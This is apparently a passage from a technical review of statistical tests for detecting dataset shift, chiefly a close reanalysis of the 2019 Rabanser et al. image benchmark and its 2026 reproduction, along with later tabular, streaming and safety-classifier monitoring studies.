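A suitable embedding can make a subtle shift easy to detect. The classifier test by CIFAR-10.1's creators did not detect a shift from CIFAR-10, but *AutoSciDACT* (2025), which embeds the images before testing for a difference, found a clear shift between 8,500 CIFAR-10 images and 1,500 CIFAR-10.1 images.

A good embedding is of little use if the next step discards too much of it. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a common score for image generators, embeds images with the Inception network and compares only the means and covariances of the embeddings. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) started from random noise and adjusted 512 images until the mean and covariance of their embeddings matched those of real photos. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, while real photos held out from the reference set scored 58.6 (lower means closer). The real photos scored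 worse because their means and covariances differed by chance from those of the reference set.

A permutation test on the same embeddings, using statistics based on similarities between images, clearly rejected the hypothesis that the two sets came from the same distribution. None of 499 shuffles produced a value as large as the original. The difference between noise and photos was still present in the embeddings, but FID lost it by using only means and covariances. Related constructions produced the same reversal with embeddings from the original DINO network, so changing the embedding does not solve the problem.

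There is less evidence for text. *ASK-NN* (2026) compared human writing with text by GPT-4, using embeddings from the multilingual-e5-large network. Most of the tests rarely missed the difference at moderate sample sizes. On these embeddings, the paper's own test could depart from its intended false-positive rate when a formula set its threshold, so the paper also includes a version that sets the threshold by shuffling the sample labels. *Uncovering Drift in Textual Data* (2023) changed the share of positive examples in samples of 5,000 texts. Four embedding networks performed about equally well, although the larger ones tended to detect the drift sooner.

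Both experiments involved large differences or differences in content, but an embedding trained to capture meaning may lose punctuation, formatting or style. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) instead trains a domain classifier directly on the texts, so that it can also learn differences in grammar and style. The classifier is a small version of the GPT-2 language model, with only two layers to limit overfitting.

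The choice of classifier can also matter for text when the test uses the classifier's scores. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) found that this choice affected how soon a KS test detected each kind of shift, although the effect was much smaller in a sensitivity analysis.

To learn how a shift affects a particular measurement, the tester needs an embedding that keeps whatever the measurement depends on. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states this requirement formally. The paper compares embedded logs from road tests of self-driving cars and corrects the cars' scores for differences in traffic. The correction is valid only if road situations with the same embedding have the same expected score in both sets of logs. For example, if rain makes the cars brake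 harder but the embedding omits rain, the corrected comfort scores can be wrong even when the test finds no difference between the embeddings.

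## The 2019 comparison on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and its 2026 reproduction

In 2019, Rabanser and colleagues ran most of these reductions and tests on one set of simulated image shifts. KS tests on a label classifier's softmax outputs detected the most shifts. In 2026, Pullu and colleagues repeated part of the experiment and got similar figures for three of the tests, but did not retest the softmax outputs.

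### Datasets and simulated shifts

The main experiments used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Rabanser and colleagues split each dataset at random into three parts. They fitted the reductions on a training part (50,000 images for MNIST, 40,000 for CIFAR-10), took the reference sample from a validation part of 10,000 images, and took the new sample from a test part of 10,000. Because the split was random, there was no shift until they changed the test part, which they did in ten ways:

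| Shift | Change to the new sample | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Adding random noise to the pixels | Standard deviation 1, 10 or 100 |
| Image transformation | Rotating, moving and zooming images by random amounts | Up to 10°, 40° or 90°, with matching limits for the other two |
| Adversarial | Changing pixels slightly so that a classifier makes mistakes | One |
| Knock-out | Removing images of class 0 | One |
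| Transformation and knock-out | Medium transformation of half of the images, and removing images of class 0 | One |
| Only class 0 and transformation | Keeping only class 0, and a medium transformation | One |

Each shift affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. The new samples had 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000 or 10,000 images. All tests used a 5% significance level. The experimenters repeated everything for five random splits between validation and test images, keeping the training images the same.

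The main result is the detection accuracy, the share of shifted trials in which a test rejected the null hypothesis. A NeurIPS reviewer asked how Rabanser and colleagues had obtained it. Nearly all the published values for single shift types are multiples of 1/30, which suggests 30 trials per shift type, from two datasets, three shares of affected points and five splits. All ten shift types would then make 300 trials.

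The paper describes values above 0.5 as "better than chance", but a test with no power rejects in about 5% of trials, so chance level is 0.05.

### Detection accuracy by test

The table shows the average detection accuracy over all simulated shifts on both datasets.

| Test | Data tested | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS | Softmax outputs | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
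| KS | Untrained autoencoder | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| KS | Raw pixels | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| KS | Trained autoencoder | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| KS | Random projection | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| KS | PCA | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Chi-squared | Predicted classes | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Binomial | Domain classifier | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| MMD | Untrained autoencoder | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.61 | not run |
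| MMD | Trained autoencoder | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.59 | not run |
| MMD | Raw pixels | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.55 | not run |
| MMD | PCA | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.55 | not run |
| MMD | Random projection | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.54 | not run |
| MMD | Softmax outputs | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.50 | not run |

The KS tests on softmax outputs did best at every sample size except 10. With 10,000 images, only the softmax outputs and the untrained autoencoder did better than the raw pixels, and PCA did clearly worse, so reducing the number of dimensions did not help by itself. The trained autoencoder did no better than the untrained one, either with 10,000 images or when the test was MMD.

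The KS tests have an advantage on softmax outputs because there are only ten outputs, one per class. With 1,000 images per sample, the corrected threshold for the KS gap is 0.077, compared with 0.108 for 3,072 pixel values. The difference is larger in tiny samples. If both samples have ten images, a test on 3,072 pixel values can reject only if, for at least one of them, the ten reference values are all higher or all lower than the ten new values, which is a gap of 1. With ten softmax outputs, a gap of 0.8 in one output is enough.

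Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that per-feature KS tests did about as well as MMD despite the heavy correction. But which test did better depended on the data. With 1,000 images, MMD scored 0.61 and the KS tests 0.56 on the untrained autoencoder's features, while on softmax outputs MMD scored 0.50 and the KS tests 0.70.

The large gap on softmax outputs probably arises because an accurate classifier is nearly certain about most images. Suppose its top probability is about 0.9999 for unchanged images and about 0.99 for slightly altered ones. The KS statistic is close to 1, because the KS test uses only the order of the values. The MMD uses distances, and these two outputs are only about 0.01 apart, while outputs for images of different classes are about 1.4 apart. A Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth suited to the larger distance treats the altered and unaltered images as practically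 identical.

### The domain classifier

Rabanser and colleagues used a ResNet-18, a standard image network with about 11 million adjustable weights, as their domain classifier. With ten images per sample and half of them used for training, the network trains on ten images in total and must assign at least nine of the other ten to the correct sample for the two-sided binomial test to reject. Under p = q the test rejects about 2% of the time, well below the 5% significance level. The classifier's detection accuracy was 0.01 with 10 images and 0.03 with 20, but it caught up with most of the other tests at 1,000.

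These figures come from one large network trained on small samples, so they may not hold for domain classifiers in general. On the same shifts, the AutoML classifier of Kübler and colleagues later reached 87% with 10,000 images, compared with 79% for softmax outputs in 2019. The ranking of the methods in the table therefore depends partly on how much effort went into the classifier.

### Results by type of shift

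The best reduction was the softmax outputs for KS and the untrained autoencoder for MMD. Rabanser and colleagues broke down the results for these two combinations.

| Shift | KS, 100 images | KS, 1,000 images | KS, 10,000 images | MMD, 100 images | MMD, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small noise | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Medium noise | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Large noise | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
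| Small transformation | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Medium transformation | 0.67 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Large transformation | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| Adversarial | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Knock-out | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Transformation and knock-out | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Only class 0 and transformation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

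Neither test showed any sign of detecting the small noise. A value of 0.10 means three rejections in 30 trials, and a test with no power gets at least that many about 19% of the time. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, is also invisible to people. The paper's text lists medium noise among both the easy and the hard shifts, but in its figures medium noise was hard to detect.

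The KS tests on softmax outputs had their largest advantage on the adversarial images, with 0.83 against 0.40 at 1,000 images. The fast gradient sign method, which produced these images, moves each pixel a small step in whichever direction increases a classifier's error. A test on a classifier's outputs is therefore well suited to detecting them, at least if the attack targeted the same classifier or a similar one.

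The order was different for noise: with 1,000 images, MMD averaged 0.46 over the three noise levels and KS averaged 0.40. An experimenter who tested only noise, to simulate faulty sensors, might have recommended MMD on the features of an untrained autoencoder.

The figures for knock-out are low partly because the shift is small. In CIFAR-10, removing 10% of class 0 lowers its share of the images from 10% to 9.1%. With 1,000 images per sample, even a two-proportion test on the true labels would detect this only about 11% of the time. Averaged over the three versions of the shift, that test would have a power of about 0.70, compared with 0.40 for the KS tests on softmax outputs.

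### Results by share of affected points

Detection accuracy increased with the share of affected points:

| Share affected | KS, 100 images | KS, 1,000 images | KS, 10,000 images | MMD, 100 images | MMD, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| 50% | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.78 |

The meaning of the share depends on the shift. For knock-out, "10%" is a tenth of class 0, or about 1% of all images. For the two combined shifts, the share applies to only one of the two changes, and the other stays large. For example, when only class 0 remains, 90% of the original images have been removed, even if the transformation affects only 10% of the remaining images.

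The KS tests nearly always detected the combined shifts, which raises the averages in the first row. Without those shifts, detection accuracy at the 10% share drops to roughly 0.43 with 1,000 images and to less than 0.1 with 100. This is consistent with how the KS test works, because changing 10% of the images creates a true gap of at most 0.10, while the threshold for ten features and 100 images per sample is 0.24. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection might work better when so few images change.

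They also grouped the shifts by intensity. For KS on softmax outputs with 100 images, detection accuracy was 0.14 for small shifts, 0.38 for medium and 0.82 for large. With 10,000 images, it was 0.54, 0.76 and 1.00. The grouping is somewhat arbitrary, because it counts every knock-out as small, even the removal of a whole class, and both combined shifts as large.

### How far the averages can be trusted

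An average over ten shift types gives each a weight of 10%, however common it is in practice. Five of the ten involve rotating, moving and zooming the images, and only one is a pure label shift. A hospital mainly concerned about a change in the share of sick patients would need different weights.

The figures also average over the two datasets, which one reviewer of the paper by Rabanser and colleagues found "a bit odd". An average of 0.50 could mean that a test detects half of the shifts on each dataset, or all of them on MNIST and none on CIFAR-10. The final paper kept these averages, although its supplement has separate plots for each dataset.

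Each combination, such as large noise on half of the CIFAR-10 images, was tested on only five splits. A test with a power of 55% would still detect the shift in all five about 5% of the time. The averages over 300 trials are more precise, but small differences between them mean little. With 10,000 images, the average power was 0.02 higher for the softmax outputs than for the untrained autoencoder, a difference of about six trials. The splits also shared the same training images and fitted reductions, so the spread between their results does not include the variation from retraining the label classifier.

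An earlier draft of the paper by Rabanser and colleagues shows how much such figures can change, even though its shifts and sample sizes were nearly the same:

| Detection accuracy | Earlier draft | Final paper |
|---|---|---|
| KS on softmax outputs, 1,000 images | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| KS on softmax outputs, 10,000 images | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| KS on untrained autoencoder, 10,000 images | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| MMD on raw pixels, 1,000 images | 0.18 | 0.55 |
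| KS on softmax outputs, adversarial images only, 1,000 images | 0.34 | 0.83 |

The draft concluded that per-feature tests outperformed MMD, but the final version concluded only that they were comparable. In the draft, the untrained autoencoder also did slightly better than the softmax outputs with 10,000 images. Random variation cannot explain a jump from 0.18 to 0.55 over about 300 trials, so the implementation probably changed. Softmax outputs did well at small and medium sample sizes in both versions, and this result is more reliable than the exact order of the other methods.

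The experimenters ran MMD on at most 1,000 images because the test takes a long time to run. The results therefore don't show whether MMD would have kept its lead over KS on the autoencoder's features, where KS rose from 0.56 to 0.77 between 1,000 and 10,000 images.

The choice of kernel may also have reduced its power. A reviewer asked whether it could have affected the results. The formula in the paper is

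k(x, y) = exp(−d² / σ)

where σ is the median distance. The standard median heuristic divides by twice the square of this distance instead. For MNIST images with pixel values between 0 and 1, the median distance is about 10, so a typical pair would score exp(−10), or 0.00005, instead of 0.61. This corresponds to a bandwidth of 2.2, about a fifth of what the median heuristic gives. If the experiments followed the printed formula, the MMD tests on raw pixels used a much narrower kernel than usual.

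According to the meta-review of the paper by Rabanser and colleagues, the main point against accepting it was that it lacked a comparison with methods other than two-sample tests, but the contribution was sufficient without one. The final tables still contain only two-sample tests. One reviewer also noted that the experiments covered only images and no data that arrive over time, but saw a clear message for engineers, which was to combine a pretrained classifier with one-dimensional tests.

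### False positives without a shift

Rabanser and colleagues ran the tests on data without a shift but did not publish a table of false-positive rates. The supplement plots p-values for random splits of four image datasets and for the original splits published by the datasets' creators. The tests detected a shift in the original split of MNIST but not in a random one. In a separate experiment with photos of 100 objects taken from many angles, the tests found no shift between two random halves of the photos, but found one when the reference and new samples showed the objects from different sides.

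These checks could detect a test that nearly always rejects, but they cannot confirm a false-positive rate of 5%. A test with a rate of 20% has a 33% chance of producing no false positives in five runs. In theory, most of the tests should not reject too often, because the experimenters fitted the reductions on separate images and used a permutation test for MMD.

However, the tests are not all guaranteed to have false-positive rates close to 5%, and a test with a lower rate loses detection accuracy. This affects the domain classifier in tiny samples and the KS tests on raw MNIST pixels. Many of these pixels are black in nearly every image, which produces ties, and pixels that are always black still count towards the Bonferroni correction. For the chi-squared test with ten images and ten classes, the expected count is about one image per class, too few for the formula to be accurate. Different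 false-positive rates may therefore explain part of the spread between the methods at small sample sizes.

### The 2026 reproduction

Pullu and colleagues repeated the protocol to check their own implementations before using them on other data. They ran KS on raw pixels, KS on 32 sparse random projections, and MMD, and compared the results with the published figures. They used the same datasets, ten types of shift, three shares of affected points and five splits.

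For each of the three tests, the mean absolute difference between the reproduced and published detection accuracy, over all sample sizes, was between 0.030 and 0.053. Two runs of 300 independent trials each would differ by about 0.03 on average by chance alone if the true rate were 50%. The reproduced figures were within 0.007 of the published ones for KS on raw pixels with 10,000 images and for MMD with 1,000 images.

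The projected KS tests matched less well. Their detection accuracy was 0.140 lower than in 2019 with 10 images (about 0.01 instead of 0.15) and 0.137 lower with 1,000 (about 0.41 instead of 0.55). At 1,000 images, projected KS and MMD on raw pixels were practically tied in the 2019 table, but MMD was well ahead in the reproduction.

Pullu and colleagues attribute the difference at 10 images to the small number of values the KS gap can take at that sample size. A change in how the software computes p-values could also cause it. With ten images in each sample, the exact p-value for a gap of 0.8 is 0.0021, and a common approximation gives 0.0012. The threshold for 32 features is 0.0016, so the test would reject only with the approximation. The difference at 1,000 images remains unexplained.

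The reproduction reports MNIST and CIFAR-10 separately, which the 2019 tables did not. With 1,000 images, all three tests detected 100% of the combined shifts on MNIST and about 60% on CIFAR-10. For knock-out shifts, MMD detected 60% on MNIST and 27% on CIFAR-10, while neither KS test exceeded 27% on MNIST or 13% on CIFAR-10. These differences support the reviewer's doubt about averaging over the datasets.

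Averaged over both datasets, the MMD test on raw pixels detected 13 of 30 knock-out shifts in the reproduction, and the KS tests on softmax outputs detected 12 of 30 in 2019. Knock-out is the only pure label shift in the comparison, and BBSD did no better on it than MMD on raw pixels, even though BBSD has a theoretical guarantee for label shift. These results come from different runs and few trials, but they suggest that the softmax outputs led the 2019 ranking mainly because they did better on other kinds of shift.

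Adversarial shifts were the hardest to detect. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 images, both KS tests detected none of them, and MMD detected one in 15 (7%). Pullu and colleagues attribute this to the attack, which targets the classifier's decision boundary and barely changes the distribution of each pixel. This is compatible with the 0.83 for softmax outputs in 2019, because a small change in the pixels can cause a large change in a classifier's outputs. How easily a test detects an adversarial shift therefore depends heavily on the data representation.

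The reproduction also reports median p-values. The next table shows the smallest sample size at which the median fell below 0.05, meaning that about half or more of the trials led to a rejection. The KS tests ran with up to 10,000 images and MMD with up to 1,000.

| Shift | Share affected | KS on raw pixels | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 10% | 10,000 | not reached |
| Noise | 50% | 200 | not reached |
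| Noise | 100% | 50 | 1,000 |
| Image transformation | 10% | not reached | not reached |
| Image transformation | 50% | 500 | 500 |
| Image transformation | 100% | 200 | 200 |
| Knock-out | 10% | not reached | not reached |
| Knock-out | 50% | 10,000 | not reached |
| Knock-out | 100% | 10,000 | 500 |

KS on raw pixels needed far fewer images than MMD to detect noise, which changes each pixel's distribution, but far more to detect the complete removal of a class, which changes many pixels together. For the combined shifts, both tests reached a median below 0.05 with just 50 images, even at the 10% share. One would expect this if the part of the shift that does not depend on the share is easy to detect.

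Pullu and colleagues did not reproduce the tests on softmax outputs, predicted classes, PCA or autoencoder features, or the domain classifier. The reproduction supports the 2019 figures only for KS and MMD on raw pixels. The finding that softmax outputs work best still rests on the original experiments, which used one network design and two small image datasets.

The 2026 reproduction included two tests that the 2019 comparison lacked, and reported false-positive results for both from 60 comparisons without a shift. One of them, an MMD test with 500 random Fourier features and a permutation p-value, had a false-positive rate compatible with 5% at every sample size. This estimate is rough, because three false positives in 60 comparisons would fit any true rate between about 2% and 14%. On shifted data, the test performed about as well as the exact MMD test, and it can also run on 10,000 images.

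The other addition was the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects both samples onto random directions and averages how far the points of one sample would have to move to match the other. With a fixed cut-off of 0.05, it falsely detected a shift in 50% to 100% of the comparisons without one. The same cut-off had produced a false-positive rate of about 10% on the Trendyol table, so a tolerable result on one dataset doesn't rule out the cut-off being useless on another.

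## Why later comparisons rank the tests differently

KS tests on softmax outputs detected the most shifts in the 2019 comparison. In later studies, per-feature KS tests, domain classifiers or an approximate MMD test ranked first, and in one study MMD detected nothing. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experimenters planted different shifts in different kinds of data, and several tests failed due to an unrepresentative sample, a badly placed threshold or an unsuitable default setting.

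### Shifts that change only the labelling rule

Pullu and colleagues ran their tests on 20 artificial data streams from five families. In each stream the rule that assigns labels to inputs changes at three points, while the distribution of the inputs stays the same, so these are pure concept shifts. They compared the first half of each stream with the second half. Every test detected either all the streams in a family or none of them:

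| Tests | SEA | SINE | STAGGER | MIXED | Random Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD, projected KS, sliced Wasserstein | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Per-feature KS with Bonferroni correction | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Measures for single features | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The last column is misleading because the Random Tree generator accidentally rescales the class column at each change, which makes the shift visible in a single column.

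The joint tests in the first row could detect these shifts only because each data point included its class label, as Pullu and colleagues acknowledge. The tests may have responded to a change in the proportions of the labels, in the relationship between inputs and labels, or in both.

Since the inputs did not change, only the label's own distribution could have, so the KS detections on SEA and STAGGER presumably reflect a change in the label shares. On SINE, the KS p-value stayed near 1 even in a second experiment with windows of 5,000 points. The label shares there can hardly have changed, so the joint tests probably detected a change in the link between inputs and label. Pullu and colleagues suggest checking this by testing the inputs alone, the labels alone, and the input-label pairs with shuffled labels. The method of Maia Polo and colleagues already has separate tests for the inputs,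 the labels, the pairs and both conditional distributions.

The comparison of stream halves included no unchanged streams, so a test could score perfectly and still be prone to false positives. This is a concern for the sliced Wasserstein distance, whose fixed cut-off produced false positives in at least half of the image comparisons without a shift. The evidence for MMD is stronger. In the second experiment, two adjacent windows moved along each stream 1,000 points at a time, and on SEA, MIXED and Random Tree the MMD p-value fell below 0.05 around every change and stayed high elsewhere. Projected KS detected everything in the first experiment but succeeded only partially in the second, and only in two families.

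### Unrepresentative samples and badly placed thresholds

The Trendyol experiment also changed only the relation between inputs and labels. Its table of 137.5 million rows feeds a live recommendation system but contains no real outcome to use as a label, so Pullu and colleagues made one from the visual similarity of products. They then switched some rows to a second rule based on the similarity of the products' texts. Where the second rule applied to every row, it flipped about 26% of the labels in the strong version and about 1.4% in the weak version. The experiment used four patterns of change for each version (sudden, gradual, incremental and recurring), which makes eight scenarios.

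They divided the data into 50 consecutive buckets and compared each with a fixed reference sample, using 11 columns including the label. The table gives averages over all eight scenarios, and its last column is the correlation between the test statistic and the amount of drift in each bucket.

| Test | New rows per bucket | Reference rows | Drifted buckets flagged | Unchanged buckets flagged | Correlation with drift |
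|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-feature KS | 20,000 | 10,000 | 100% | 100% | −0.09 |
| Projected KS | 20,000 | 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |
| Exact MMD | 3,000 | 3,000 | 100% | 98.4% | −0.02 |
| MMD with random Fourier features | 2.75 million | 100,000 | 40.2% | 3.2% | 0.43 |
| Sliced Wasserstein | 2.75 million | 100,000 | 48.2% | 10.0% | 0.42 |

The KS tests used the first 10,000 rows of the reference table and the first 20,000 rows of each bucket instead of random draws. Two columns contained identifiers, one with about 5.9 million different values. Even without drift, their distributions differed between the two sets of rows by a KS gap of about 0.20. For samples of this size and 11 columns, the Bonferroni-corrected threshold is about 0.021, so the test rejected every time.

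These rejections were correct only in that the sampled rows did differ. The planted drift produced a gap of about 0.06 in the label column, almost three times the threshold. Per-feature KS might therefore have detected the strong drift without the identifier columns, provided the other columns did not also differ between the samples. Pullu and colleagues recommend removing such columns or matching the sampling, but they tested neither remedy.

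They suspect that exact MMD failed because its bandwidth varied slightly from bucket to bucket, but the positional sampling is at least as plausible a cause. A different cut-off would not have helped much, because the statistic hardly followed the drift. The approximate version used about 900 times as many rows from each bucket, so its success does not show that random Fourier features improve MMD. On the image data, where both versions had the same samples, they performed about equally well.

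Pullu and colleagues also set the threshold for the approximate MMD test differently. They took the 99th percentile of the statistic over the 29 buckets before the drift in one scenario and rounded it up to 0.003, rather than using a permutation test. With millions of rows from a live shop, a permutation test would reject nearly every time, since customers behave differently by day and by hour. With the threshold from earlier buckets, the test instead checks whether a bucket differs from the reference more than buckets usually do, which is closer to what an operator wants to know.

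On strong drift, this test flagged 95% of the affected buckets when the change was sudden, 83% when it was recurring, and 71% when it was gradual or incremental, which averages to the study's reported 80.4%. The 3.2% false-positive rate amounts to one wrongly flagged bucket in each scenario. It was probably bucket 25 each time, where natural variation pushed the statistic to about 20 times its usual level. That bucket also largely determined the threshold. One false positive in 29 buckets is compatible with a true rate from 0.6% to 17%, and each scenario ran only once.

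On weak drift, the approximate MMD test flagged no affected buckets. The sliced Wasserstein distance flagged 10% to 17% of them, but also 8% to 10% of the unchanged ones. The samples were large enough to reveal this drift, which raises the share of positive labels by about 0.6 percentage points. With 100,000 reference rows, the sampling error of that share is about 0.13 points. A direct test of the label share could have detected the change if the buckets had otherwise been alike. The MMD test missed it because its threshold had to be high enough to allow for natural variation in all 11 columns.

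Leong encountered both problems with safety classifiers, which score how harmful a user's prompt is. In one experiment, Leong compared a KS test on the latest 100 scores with a betting test, a sequential test that accumulates evidence over the whole stream. When 30% of the prompts came from a shifted source, the betting test detected the shift in all 10 streams and KS in 4. But KS used a reference sample of 100 scores, while the betting test used the average of 500. With the same 500 scores as its reference, KS also detected the shift in all 10 streams, after an average of 72 prompts compared with 123 for the betting test. Leong withdrew an earlier claim that the betting test was better at low rates of contamination.

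In another experiment, Leong set the KS threshold on harmless prompts from one dataset and then monitored a mixture that also included general conversation, code and creative writing. All the prompts in the mixture were harmless, but the false-positive rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on the mixture instead lowered the rate to 2.6%. This experiment used only one of the study's four classifiers, a fine-tuned version of the language model DeBERTa.

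### Default settings and daily testing

A monitoring system repeats its test every day, so false alarms accumulate over time, just as they do when it tests many features. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) measured how often common detectors raise false alarms, using the Adult Income dataset, which has about 30,000 rows of US census data and 14 features.

Singh compared a fixed reference sample with a new random batch on each of 30 days without drift. Singh then gradually raised the ages in the new batches over ten days, by up to 5, 10, 15 or 20 years, and kept the other features the same. Each experiment ran with five random seeds. The table shows the share of drift days with an alarm and the average number of false-alarm days out of 30, both for batches of 200 rows.

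| Detector | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years | False-alarm days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS | 30% | 68% | 86% | 90% | 0.2 |
| Population stability index | 40% | 66% | 74% | 84% | 1.6 |
| Least-squares density difference | 8% | 48% | 64% | 74% | 0.2 |
| Domain classifier | 0% | 0% | 28% | 46% | 0.4 |
| MMD | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.0 |

The population stability index (PSI) compares the share of the data in each of ten bins, and the least-squares density difference (LSDD) is another kernel method. Because the ages rose gradually, the percentages mainly measure how early each detector reacted. In the 20-year drift, KS raised its first alarm after about two days, and the domain classifier after more than six.

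The experiment suits KS because the whole change is in one feature, but that does not explain why MMD completely missed a 20-year shift in age. Singh blames the default kernel settings. These may have failed because of the scales of the features, which do not affect KS. One column in this dataset is a census sampling weight, which typically differs by tens of thousands between two people. The description of the preprocessing does not include rescaling. Without it, the sampling weight dominates the distance between two rows, and a 20-year difference in age has practically no effect on their similarity.

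The domain classifier was a logistic regression that raised an alarm if its AUC reached 0.6. Ages in this dataset have a standard deviation of about 13 years, so sorting the rows by age alone gives an AUC of about 0.7 once the 10-year shift is complete. The classifier never reached 0.6 with this shift, so it must have made poor use of the age column, perhaps again because of the unequal scales. The fixed cut-off was also too loose for small batches and unnecessarily strict for large ones, since it caused three false-alarm days out of 30 with 50 rows and none with 350 or more.

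PSI has the same problem, but more severely. Singh used the customary cut-off of 0.2. With ten bins and only 50 rows, chance alone gives a feature an average PSI of about 0.18, which is probably why PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days without drift. With 300 rows or more, it raised none.

The thresholds of the other tests are less clear. With 14 independent features and no correction, KS tests at the 5% level should raise a false alarm on about half of all days. Singh found false alarms on at most 0.4 days out of 30. The numbers were the same with and without the Bonferroni correction, although Singh writes that the correction substantially reduced false alarms. The software may have applied a correction in both cases.

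MMD needs no such correction because it is a single test on all the features. At the 5% level, it should have raised false alarms on about 1.5 days out of 30, but it averaged 0.18 days across all batch sizes, or 0.6%. This is close to the 0.7% level that Singh gives for the corrected tests (although dividing 5% by 14 gives 0.36%). If MMD ran at that stricter level throughout, it had less power than the comparison suggests, though this alone would be unlikely to reduce its detection rate to zero.

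The MMD result therefore reflects this configuration more than the test itself. With the ordinary median bandwidth, the approximate MMD test in *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* detected all the planted shifts. A user who standardises the columns first might get a very different ranking from Singh's.

### Tabular data

In *Ensembling Shift Detectors*, Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2021) ran the largest comparison on tabular data, with 21 datasets, ten types of shift, and samples of 10 to 2,000 rows. They tested a random forest domain classifier, BBSD with a random forest label classifier, and KS tests on the raw features and on two reduced versions of them. They left out MMD because Rabanser and colleagues had found it comparable to combined per-feature tests.

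The ranking differed from the one for images. With 1,000 rows, KS on the raw features gave the right answer in 69% of the cases, the domain classifier in 66%, KS on the label classifier's probabilities in 54%, and the chi-squared test on predicted classes in 27%. These figures include one case without a shift for each dataset, so a detector that never reports a shift would score 9%. The next table shows detection rates for eight of the ten types of shift, and its last column is for an ensemble explained below.

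| Shift | KS on label probabilities | KS on raw features | Domain classifier | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing part of the largest class | 23% | 11% | 0% | 34% |
| Small random noise | 74% | 96% | 100% | 99% |
| Adversarial, ZOO method | 21% | 43% | 42% | 45% |
| Adversarial, boundary method | 72% | 77% | 70% | 98% |
| Dropping rows far from the average | 4% | 20% | 10% | 34% |
| Dropping rows with low feature values | 42% | 71% | 70% | 72% |
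| Keeping rows close to the smallest class | 44% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Replacing rows with interpolated ones | 57% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

KS on the label probabilities did best among the single tests only when the label shares changed. Four of the ten types of shift were forms of selection bias, which can change the inputs without changing the predictions much, and the 2019 comparison had none of these. Most of the datasets have only two classes, so the label classifier reduces each row to a single number, whereas it gives ten probabilities for a CIFAR-10 image. Individual table columns are also more informative than individual pixels, so there is less reason to reduce the columns to fewer numbers.

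The small size of the shift helps explain the domain classifier's 0% in the first row. If the largest class makes up 76% of the rows, removing a quarter of it lowers its share only to 70%. Even a classifier given every row's label can then tell old rows from new ones with only 53% accuracy, which is very hard to distinguish from chance with 1,000 rows per sample.

Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt averaged the p-values of five runs and counted a detection if the average was below the significance level, so the rates in the table are not ordinary estimates of power. At the 5% level, a test whose p-values are close to zero in four runs still fails if the fifth is above 0.25. This penalises tests whose results vary between runs. Without a shift, the average has a less than one in 100,000 chance of falling below 0.05, so false positives are too rare to compare.

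The ensemble combines KS tests on the raw features with KS tests on the label probabilities and applies a Bonferroni correction. It also sets its significance level separately for each dataset by comparing random splits of unchanged data 100 times and using the p-value that only 5% of the comparisons fall below. This matters most when there are two classes, because their probabilities always add up to 1 and the correction halves the significance level unnecessarily. On the two-class datasets, the adjusted level for BBSD averaged 8.9% instead of 2.5%.

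With 2,000 rows, the ensemble was right in 83% of cases, compared with 75% for KS on the raw features. But the single tests in that comparison used the standard significance level, so part of the ensemble's lead comes from the adjustment, which also clearly improved KS on the raw features in a separate comparison of single tests. A stronger reason to use an ensemble is that it was best or nearly best for every type of shift.

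BBSD also depends on the accuracy of its label classifier. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt replaced a growing share of the classifier's predictions with random ones. When its average accuracy fell from 87% to 52%, the detection rate for small noise fell from 82% to 42%, and at 40% accuracy it was zero. Detectors that monitor a model's errors have a similar weakness. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, found that one detector could rank first or last on the same stream, depending on the model it monitored.

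### Medical images and safety classifiers

On medical images, Roschewitz and colleagues found a similar division between the tests. They also combined two kinds of test, but paired BBSD with MMD on embeddings rather than with per-feature KS. A joint test like MMD is a natural choice for embeddings because they have many features that mean little individually.

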